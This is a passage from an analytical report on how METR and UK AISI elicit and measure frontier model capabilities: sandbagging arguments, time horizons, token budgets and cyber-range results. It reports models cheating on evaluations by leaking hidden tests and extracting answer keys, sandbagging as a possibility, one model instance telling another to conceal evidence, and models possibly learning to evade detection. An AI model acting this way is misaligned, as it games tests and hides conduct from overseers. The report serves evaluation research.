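METR did not train either model on dangerous tasks, so it relied on the argument that sandbagging was unlikely. Part of that argument had already weakened. The Redwood essay suggested that models of the time could barely think of sandbagging as a strategy, but GPT-5 could sometimes recognise a test, and METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks fairly easily. The argument that the results fit the trend held up better. To sandbag and still match the trend, a model would have to lower its scores on many tasks by just the right amount, without having seen the trend line, and keep them consistent with its scores on other benchmarks. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was wide enough to include a true time horizon more than twice the estimate, so the trend could not rule out moderate sandbagging.

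All this makes a reasonable case that METR had not missed something enormous, which was what its conclusion required. The case would be much weaker for a model near a dangerous level of capability. METR made the same point about GPT-5, and expected that such models would need stricter methods, perhaps including better elicitation through fine-tuning.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

METR had far better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reports that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, the model's raw reasoning, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and a guide to setting up Codex. METR had lacked most of this for o1. Even so, it did not produce a time horizon it was willing to endorse.

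GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Counting them as successes instead of failures therefore raised the estimate by a factor of more than 20, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

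The effect is easier to see on a single task. Suppose that the model solves it honestly in s runs, passes by cheating in c runs and fails honestly in f runs. Its success rate is then

s / (s + c + f) if cheating counts as failure,

s / (s + f) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and

(s + c) / (s + c + f) if cheating counts as success.

If a model succeeds honestly in one of six runs, cheats in three and fails in two, its success rate is 17% when cheating counts as failure, 33% when the cheating runs are discarded, and 67% when cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six, the first method gives 0%, the second leaves no data, and the third gives 100%. METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several informative long tasks. As a result, the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time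 work at the upper end.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate what the model could do, as it may have done with o3, but counting it as a success can overstate it, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do 100 hours of engineering. It has shown some skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which may matter for a cyber assessment, but a time horizon should not measure that skill.

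Discarding the runs where the model cheated is neutral only if it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding removes many runs that would have been failures and makes the model look too strong. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high in one respect, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement, and the 270-hour estimate was far outside the range its tasks could measure. It instead looked at the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

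That conclusion is plausible, and fully automated research is a high bar. But it relied less on METR's own test than the conclusion about GPT-5 did. The trend predicts what a typical new model can do, and it is weakest at detecting the unusual model that a test is supposed to catch. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model and had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

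More days of access would have helped only if METR had used them to repair the tasks. Staff could have closed the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, much as they would after a spurious failure. They might also have changed the prompts, since METR thinks the wording of its scaffold and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Both remedies take staff time, and a stronger model may find another flaw in a repaired task.

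METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had reported incidents from inside the company, including one model instance telling another to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI was catching this, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR thought checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

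### When the tasks are too easy

Cheating was one reason that METR's tasks could no longer measure the strongest models, and another was that too few of the tasks were long. In 2026 METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, for which it had added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The suite had 228 tasks, but The Decoder reported that only five would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore distrusts measurements above 16 hours and gave no precise estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

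A suite with only five 16-hour tasks can fail to reveal a tenfold difference in time horizon. The March figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope b of about 0.6 in METR's time-horizon formula. With that slope, a model with a 20-hour time horizon would solve 53% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon would solve 82%. On five tasks, the weaker model would average a little under three successes and the stronger one about four. Luck or a single faulty task could easily produce a gap of one or two tasks. More attempts at the same five tasks would not help much.

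With so little information about long tasks, the estimate depends on how the model does on short ones. In March, a METR researcher demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell to 9 hours even though its results were now better. The few real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped below 50% at a longer task length.

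In this case, the published time horizon may overstate what the model can do rather than understate it. Several other changes to the analysis also lowered the estimates. When the researcher left out the tasks that METR had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the researcher thought the high scores were legitimate. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

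Errors in the estimated human times had a similar effect. When no person has completed a task, METR has to guess how long it would take, and about a fifth of those guesses are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the models that solve them. The researcher's rough correction cut the strongest models' time horizons by about 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

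These corrections mostly stayed within METR's published confidence intervals. They applied to the 50% time horizon, and many of them raised the 80% one. For the top models of early 2026, the known statistical errors mostly called for adjusting the figures downwards, whereas a reader who worries only about under-elicitation might adjust every figure upwards. Elicitation may still have been insufficient, because an evaluator can overestimate performance with one scaffold without having found a better one.

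### Claude Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5: assessing models without a time horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping that enough failures would quickly show the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended task, choose poor measures of success. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

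By September, METR had come to rely primarily on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, this included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee who tracked AI research capabilities (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a small number of its own tests. These included an open-ended research task with a written report, a dataset for judging conceptual arguments, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

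Later that month, METR (2026) again had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, and it used five tasks. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to find the longest task the model could complete. METR described the evaluation as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

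Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model's ability to do AI research at or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and engineers, and its internal measures did not show that AI had brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing was consistent with this. That testing offers limited support, because METR had not set out to verify Anthropic's thresholds, and results from only five tasks can be consistent with a fairly wide range of capabilities.

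These assessments depended even more on the developer's honesty and knowledge than the GPT-5 evaluation had, but METR learned about many more tests than it could have run in ten days. Anthropic's 212 benchmarks could reveal an unexpected strength that METR's handful of tasks would miss. But if the developer's set-ups were poor, its scores would understate what the model can do, just as METR's own scores could. METR would need details of the scaffolds and budgets to check.

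METR could still learn something from a few well-chosen tasks. METR (2026) reported in November that it considered an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks where a program can check the result. Its main evidence was the model's strong performance on the NanoGPT contest, together with information from Anthropic. The score in such a contest can keep improving as the model finds faster methods, so the test can still measure improvement after the model first succeeds.

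METR's November update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave room to measure stronger models, and the first has no answer key for a model to extract. But skilled people have to read and score the results, and METR is already short of such people.

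## The UK AI Security Institute, 2026: the same models with larger computing budgets

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found only a modest gain from budgets above 5 million tokens. In 2026 UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks, and most of them were still improving at the limit. Each comparison used the same model and scaffold and changed only the budget, so the results measure the part of the elicitation gap that comes from budget, separate from any gains from scaffolds or post-training.

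UK AISI had standardised its elicitation experiments in a protocol of July 2025. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, choose a type of analysis and guard against test material leaking into development. They look for egregious failures and fix them. They also report techniques that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

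UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes experiments with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on leading models, some released before November 2025 and some during that month. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the model. UK AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run, to keep these long runs within the model's context.

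Success rates rose throughout the range of budgets, and the newer models gained more. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI described a suite of 71 tasks later that year, and 8% of that suite would be about six tasks. Because the models made only a few attempts at each task, they might have solved one or two of those six within 10 million tokens with better luck. UK AISI acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

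Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If S_0 is the success rate at a budget x_0, the rate at a larger budget x is

S(x) = S_0 + a × log2(x/x_0)

where a is the gain per doubling. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.64 doublings, so a is 25/4.64, or about 5.4 points. Suppose that a developer has set a capability threshold at a 25% success rate. The model needs 20 points more than it showed at 2 million tokens, which takes about 3.7 doublings, and it crosses the threshold at about 26 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would have reported a model far below the threshold.

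Evaluators cannot simply keep raising the budget. By the same formula, going from 30% to 40% would require increasing the limit from 50 million tokens to about 180 million, and reaching 50% would require more than 600 million.

At 50 million tokens, however, the runs were cheap. UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

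Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success to help evaluators choose a budget:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small token budget, agents rarely succeed, so they use a lot of compute per solved task. That amount falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that were never going to succeed. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), for example, agents were using up a limit of 115,000 output tokens before they wrote anything, and doubling the limit cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen.

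UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This helps avoid waste but can still understate what a model can do. In the 5% and 30% example, if every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes 40 million tokens at the 2-million limit and about 167 million at the 50-million limit. A limit of roughly 2.9 million uses the fewest tokens per success, about 37 million, but the model succeeds less than 8% of the time. An evaluator who chose that limit would not see the model reach the 25% threshold. UK AISI drew its own cost curves for difficult challenges only, which reduces the problem because short runs rarely solve those. The lowest point on a curve still indicates what a success costs, but an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay more.

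### Simulated attacks on whole networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. UK AISI built two, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on these ranges.

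With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

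The 59% gain is almost certainly relative to what a model had achieved at 10 million tokens, not a share of the 32 steps. Gaining 59% of the 32 steps, or about 19, would have raised Opus 4.6's average to nearly 29, well above the best run by any model. A relative gain of 59% would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, or from 31% of the attack to 49%.

If Opus 4.6 did gain that much, it added about 1.7 steps with each doubling of the budget. At that rate it would need more than nine further doublings, or tens of billions of tokens, to finish all 32 steps. UK AISI reported in May that a better model, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole corporate attack within 100 million tokens in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

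The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for the newer one. That difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. As with o1, the results depended on the checkpoint as well as the computing budget.

### The same method on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI ran a larger experiment to find out whether the effect extended beyond hacking. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks and added UK AISI's earlier results on hacking tasks and the corporate cyber range. They used one simple ReAct scaffold throughout. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times, unless a second model judged that it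 was repeating itself.

For each public benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the computing budget that published evaluations typically use and measured how much the score rose with larger budgets. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest as the starting point.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
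| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins of error on the two largest gains are nearly as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On software tasks, the extra tokens barely improved results. A UK AISI post from July reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but that figure covers the step from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million. Most of the improvement came at budgets that the more generous published evaluations already allow, though an evaluator who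 used 1 million tokens would have missed it.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. They compared the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

The institute calculated g, the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and counted a curve as nearly flat if g was below 1. All ten models on the hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the corporate network, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low score and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one, so the earlier finding of no plateau no longer held for every model. The threshold is also low, since a model can count as still improving when doubling its budget would add only about 0.3 points.

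Some of the scores assume help that a user might not have. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. This feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run the code or an attacker who can see whether an attack worked, but not for somebody asking an open question in biology. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. These choices are appropriate for estimating the most a skilled user could get from a model, but they overstate what an ordinary user would get.

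### Why a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first

UK AISI draws its capability curves much as METR did for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. It runs every attempt to a high limit, then calculates what the score would have been at lower limits. These curves may understate scores at small budgets, and so exaggerate what larger budgets add, because a model that knows its limit is low can plan for it. In the power electronics experiment, telling the agent how much of its budget remained reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16.

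UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, explains why these curves rise so smoothly. UK AISI took 78 hacking tasks of its own and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. It compared this with the time the task takes a skilled person. If t is the human time, the number of tokens needed is roughly

N(t) = c × t^β

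where c is a constant and β is between about 0.7 and 1.0. At β = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and at β = 0.7 it needs about five times as many.

With a limit of B tokens, the longest task an agent can finish takes a person

t_max = (B/c)^(1/β)

Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens and β is 1. A limit of 2.5 million then allows tasks of up to 75 minutes, and a limit of 50 million allows tasks of up to 25 hours. Raising the limit doesn't help with 30-minute tasks, which the agent could already finish, but it lets the agent make a full attempt at long ones. The corporate cyber range fits this pattern. UK AISI estimated in July that the range would take an expert about 20 hours (the earlier paper said 14), and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

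Individual tasks vary widely around this average. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's hacking tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Either these tasks need unusually few tokens for their length, or the newest models use far fewer tokens than earlier ones. Running out of tokens is therefore a plausible reason for failing a long task, but an evaluator has to look at the run to know.

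The relationship is also uncertain for tasks longer than any in the data. UK AISI writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. But if β is no higher than 1, a 40-hour week should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, which is tens or hundreds of millions. The discrepancy may arise because the comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out long tasks that need more tokens than any agent was allowed, which would make β look too small.

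*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) has a similar gap in its data. It compares GPT-5.4's token use with the times of the fastest human solvers on a set of mathematical programming puzzles and finds an exponent of 0.64, but only for puzzles that the model solved at least half the time. Mathematics may need fewer extra tokens as problems get longer, or the puzzles that need the most tokens may have been left out.

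### A time horizon of 2 hours or 14

UK AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, usually at 80% reliability. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. UK AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time, although it knew that this understated what the newer models could do.

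In July it estimated horizons for larger budgets too. For the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. These figures are also for 80% reliability, on the same kind of task, so they can be combined with the doubling time:

log2(14/2) × 4.7 months ≈ 2.81 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

On that trend, an evaluator who kept to 2.5 million tokens would have expected to wait about 13 months to see a result that a larger budget already showed. When UK AISI left out individual models, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would make the delay between 11 and 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. If progress has sped up, the delay is shorter.

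The 14-hour estimate is the weakest number in this calculation because it exceeds the length of UK AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, UK AISI said that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. In July it used a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme curves and so gives an estimate even when a model solves nearly every task. That estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

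A second result from July avoids most of this difficulty. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. That is a sixfold increase, equal to about 12 months of progress at the same doubling rate. Four hours is well within the range of the tasks, so the size of this effect doesn't depend on the extrapolated figure.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary, is a weaker source and reports a smaller gain. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. Rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second chance, so some of the increase would have happened with the old budget.

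The budget affects the measured rate of progress as well. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To see how this can happen, let R be the factor by which the larger budget multiplies a model's horizon:

log2(horizon at 50 million) = log2(horizon at 2.5 million) + log2(R)

The trend at 50 million tokens is steeper because R has been growing, as newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If R were the same for every model, the two trends would rise in parallel. If horizons at the small budget doubled every 4.7 months, for example, they would double about 2.6 times in a year, compared with 4.1 times at the large budget. For that to happen, R would have to grow almost threefold over the year, for instance from 2.4 to 7.

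UK AISI's result matters for METR's argument from trend about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the error from small budgets grows with each generation of models. The small-budget trend still looks smooth, but it rises too slowly, so a forecast based on it falls further behind each year. The result doesn't show that METR's forecasts were wrong, because METR did use large budgets and found little gain from them on its own tasks.

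McFadyen and colleagues examined what the newer models do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved those tasks more reliably on five. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the progress at large budgets thus came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less came from using fewer tokens. UK AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

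### Where extra tokens help little

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. A model giving medical advice has no test it can run to check its answer. UK AISI thinks more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts, instead of using it all on one long run, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the share solved from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. So although HealthBench scores plateaued with longer runs, the model could still produce better answers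 if somebody sampled several and knew how to choose among them.

In all of UK AISI's studies, models did better on hacking tasks when given more tokens, but more tokens may not help with other security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on attack and defence under spending limits set in dollars. On attack challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% within $0.80 each and 86.4% within $2.10. On investigations of past security incidents, doubling the same model's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 11% more tool calls. Success on the investigations depended more on choosing the right searches.

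In software engineering, METR's rerun of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code supports the same conclusion, since the model's time horizon barely changed with four times as many tokens. UK AISI cites METR's results as a reason for caution about other fields. Those results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain, because METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But METR would probably have noticed a sixfold increase like the one UK AISI saw in hacking.

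More tokens may also fail to help when an agent has started with the wrong strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose task was to improve other models by training them. Agents that used more tokens got better results on two easier benchmarks but soon stopped improving on a hard mathematics benchmark. They used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy when the task needed a different one. In such a case, an evaluator would do better to change the prompt or the scaffold than to raise the token budget.

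Cheating could also account for some of the gains. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives a model more time to find a shortcut, so evaluators need to examine late successes especially carefully.

### Money and running time

A long run takes both money and time, and one can run out before the other. Money is a small obstacle for hacking tasks, since an average run with 50 million tokens costs around $10 and a run on the corporate network costs up to about $80. An evaluator who can pay a researcher for a day can pay for many such runs, so evaluators who keep a much lower token limit do so mostly out of habit or to keep results comparable.

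MirrorCode, a benchmark made by METR and the research group Epoch AI, has much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild one of 25 real programs without seeing the source code or getting human help (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest task would take an engineer weeks to months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete one task that METR and Epoch AI thought would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

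The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that a single attempt at one of the benchmark's largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. The benchmark's makers point out that other software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks to do it. Such a cap almost guarantees failure on work of this length, regardless of the model's ability.

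The models may have seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it and failed on others that they seemed to remember. Epoch AI concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results but could not rule out some effect.

For tasks of this size, time probably limits testing before a release more than money does. METR had 15 days with o3 and ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, so a 19-day run would not have finished in either window. An evaluator with more money can start many runs at once, but no single run will finish sooner unless the developer serves the model faster. Evaluators usually try the model, repair the set-up and run it again, which takes at least two weeks even with one-week runs, not counting the time to review the results.

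The original MirrorCode experiments had no time limit. For its regularly updated leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens but only 7 days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. At $2,600 each, those 90 attempts would cost $234,000. That is too much for most academic groups, but well below the $2 million ceiling METR set for a whole evaluation in 2024.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

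If the success rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, an evaluator could measure it at two small budgets and extend the line. UK AISI is working on methods of this kind but lists the question as open. Part of the difficulty is statistical. With 100 independent runs of the model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and gains 5.4 points per doubling, the measured gain between 2 million and 4 million tokens would rest on about five successes. Extending the line to 50 million tokens multiplies the error in that gain by 4.64, so the forecast of 30% has a 95% range from roughly 9% to 51%. That range is too wide to show whether the model would cross a 25% threshold.

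The line may also bend. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code, where a solution can always be improved. They compared each agent with restarting many times and keeping the best result. If eleven independent attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of ten will beat the remaining one 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale, which converts such odds into ratings, restarting therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

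Several agents improved faster than this at small budgets, but when results from the 14 problems were combined, all of them were improving more slowly by the largest budgets. An evaluator who extrapolated from the early part of the curve would have overestimated performance at larger budgets. This is the opposite error from under-elicitation, and a safety margin based on that forecast would be larger than necessary. However, Liu and colleagues measured solution quality rather than the share of tasks solved, so their curves may not carry over to UK AISI's hacking tests.

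How an evaluator divides a large token budget can also affect how well a model does. When Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions on one packing problem, the result was 264 Elo points better than with a single long session (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and 355 points better than with ten short ones. A single long run or many short ones can therefore understate what a model can do with the same number of tokens.

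Partial scores make forecasting easier. No model completed the corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero over that range, while the number of steps completed rose steadily. Many of the tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities record only success or failure, so evaluators may have no early trend to extrapolate.

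UK AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It has also released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable. Both approaches save money on tasks that a model clearly can or cannot do, which leaves more for long runs on the rest. Outsiders can apply the same check to published scores only if they know the token limits, and McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources didn't state one.

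## After release: stronger abilities found in models already tested

UK AISI's reruns changed the token budget and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Once a model is public, users change many things at once, and some of them get results that nobody saw before the release. Such a result doesn't by itself show that the pre-deployment assessment fell short. Four questions help to decide whether it did:

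- Did the result come from the same weights that the evaluators tested?
- What did the developer or evaluators report about this ability before the release?
- What did people add later: prompts, tools, tokens, more agents, expert guidance or training?
- Could a longer test have found the ability?

To answer the last question, it helps to split the elicitation gap in two. Let C_then be the best score that a well-resourced team could have got from the model at the time of the test, using only the techniques that existed then. The gap is

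G = C_use − C_test = (C_use − C_then) + (C_then − C_test)

Under-elicitation is the gap between a model's score in the test (C_test) and the score it could have reached with the best methods of the day (C_then). The gap between C_then and its score in later use (C_use) comes from techniques that people invented after the test, which no amount of extra testing would have supplied. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model scored 40% in the test, could have scored 50% with the best methods of the day, and scores 70% a year later. Under-elicitation accounts for only 10 of the 30 points gained.

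The formula also assumes that somebody measured the ability before release. If nobody did, there is no C_test, and the new result shows that the test left out a subject. More time would help only if the testers spent it on that subject. The unnamed GPT-4 tester who spoke of dangerous capabilities found two months into testing did not give enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

### Prompting GPT-4 for medical exams

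*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), published eight months after GPT-4's release, used a prompting method called Medprompt to challenge the common assumption that a general model could not match one trained intensively on specialist material.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method's three parts. For each exam question, a program looks up similar questions with known answers and puts them in the prompt as examples. The examples include reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote, which encourages the model to reason before it answers. The program then asks the question several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and combines the answers. Shuffling reduces the effect of any preference the model has for, say, the first option.

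Combining answers helps because a model that is usually right on a question will be right more often in a vote. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five attempts are correct is

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) + 10p^3(1 − p)^2

At p = 0.7 this gives 84%. At p = 0.3 it gives 16%, so voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. A vote needs no outside check, unlike pass@k, which needs somebody to recognise the correct answer.

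With Medprompt, GPT-4 beat the previous best results on all nine benchmarks in a medical suite. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, it passed 90% for the first time and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. That implies error rates of just under 10% for GPT-4 and about 13.5% for the specialist model, a lead of roughly 4 percentage points. Because this compares GPT-4 with another model, it doesn't measure how much Medprompt added to GPT-4's own score, although each of Medprompt's three parts raised that score significantly.

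Medprompt is a fairly good example of under-elicitation. It involved no further training or medical experts, and it needed about a tenth as many calls to the model as Med-PaLM 2, a specialist competitor. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and voting were all familiar techniques when OpenAI released GPT-4, so a team with a few extra weeks could probably have found most of the gain before release. However, OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in June 2023, so the weights may have differed from those it tested before release. The lower score also came from an earlier study of GPT-4 on medical exams, not a safety test, so no capability threshold depended on it.

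### What enhancements are worth in training compute

A month after Medprompt, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorted them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and generating better data for further training. The techniques' raw gains are hard to compare because they help with different tasks; a web browser, for example, may add 20 points on one benchmark and nothing on another.

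Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, and P_e(C) the score of the same model with the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

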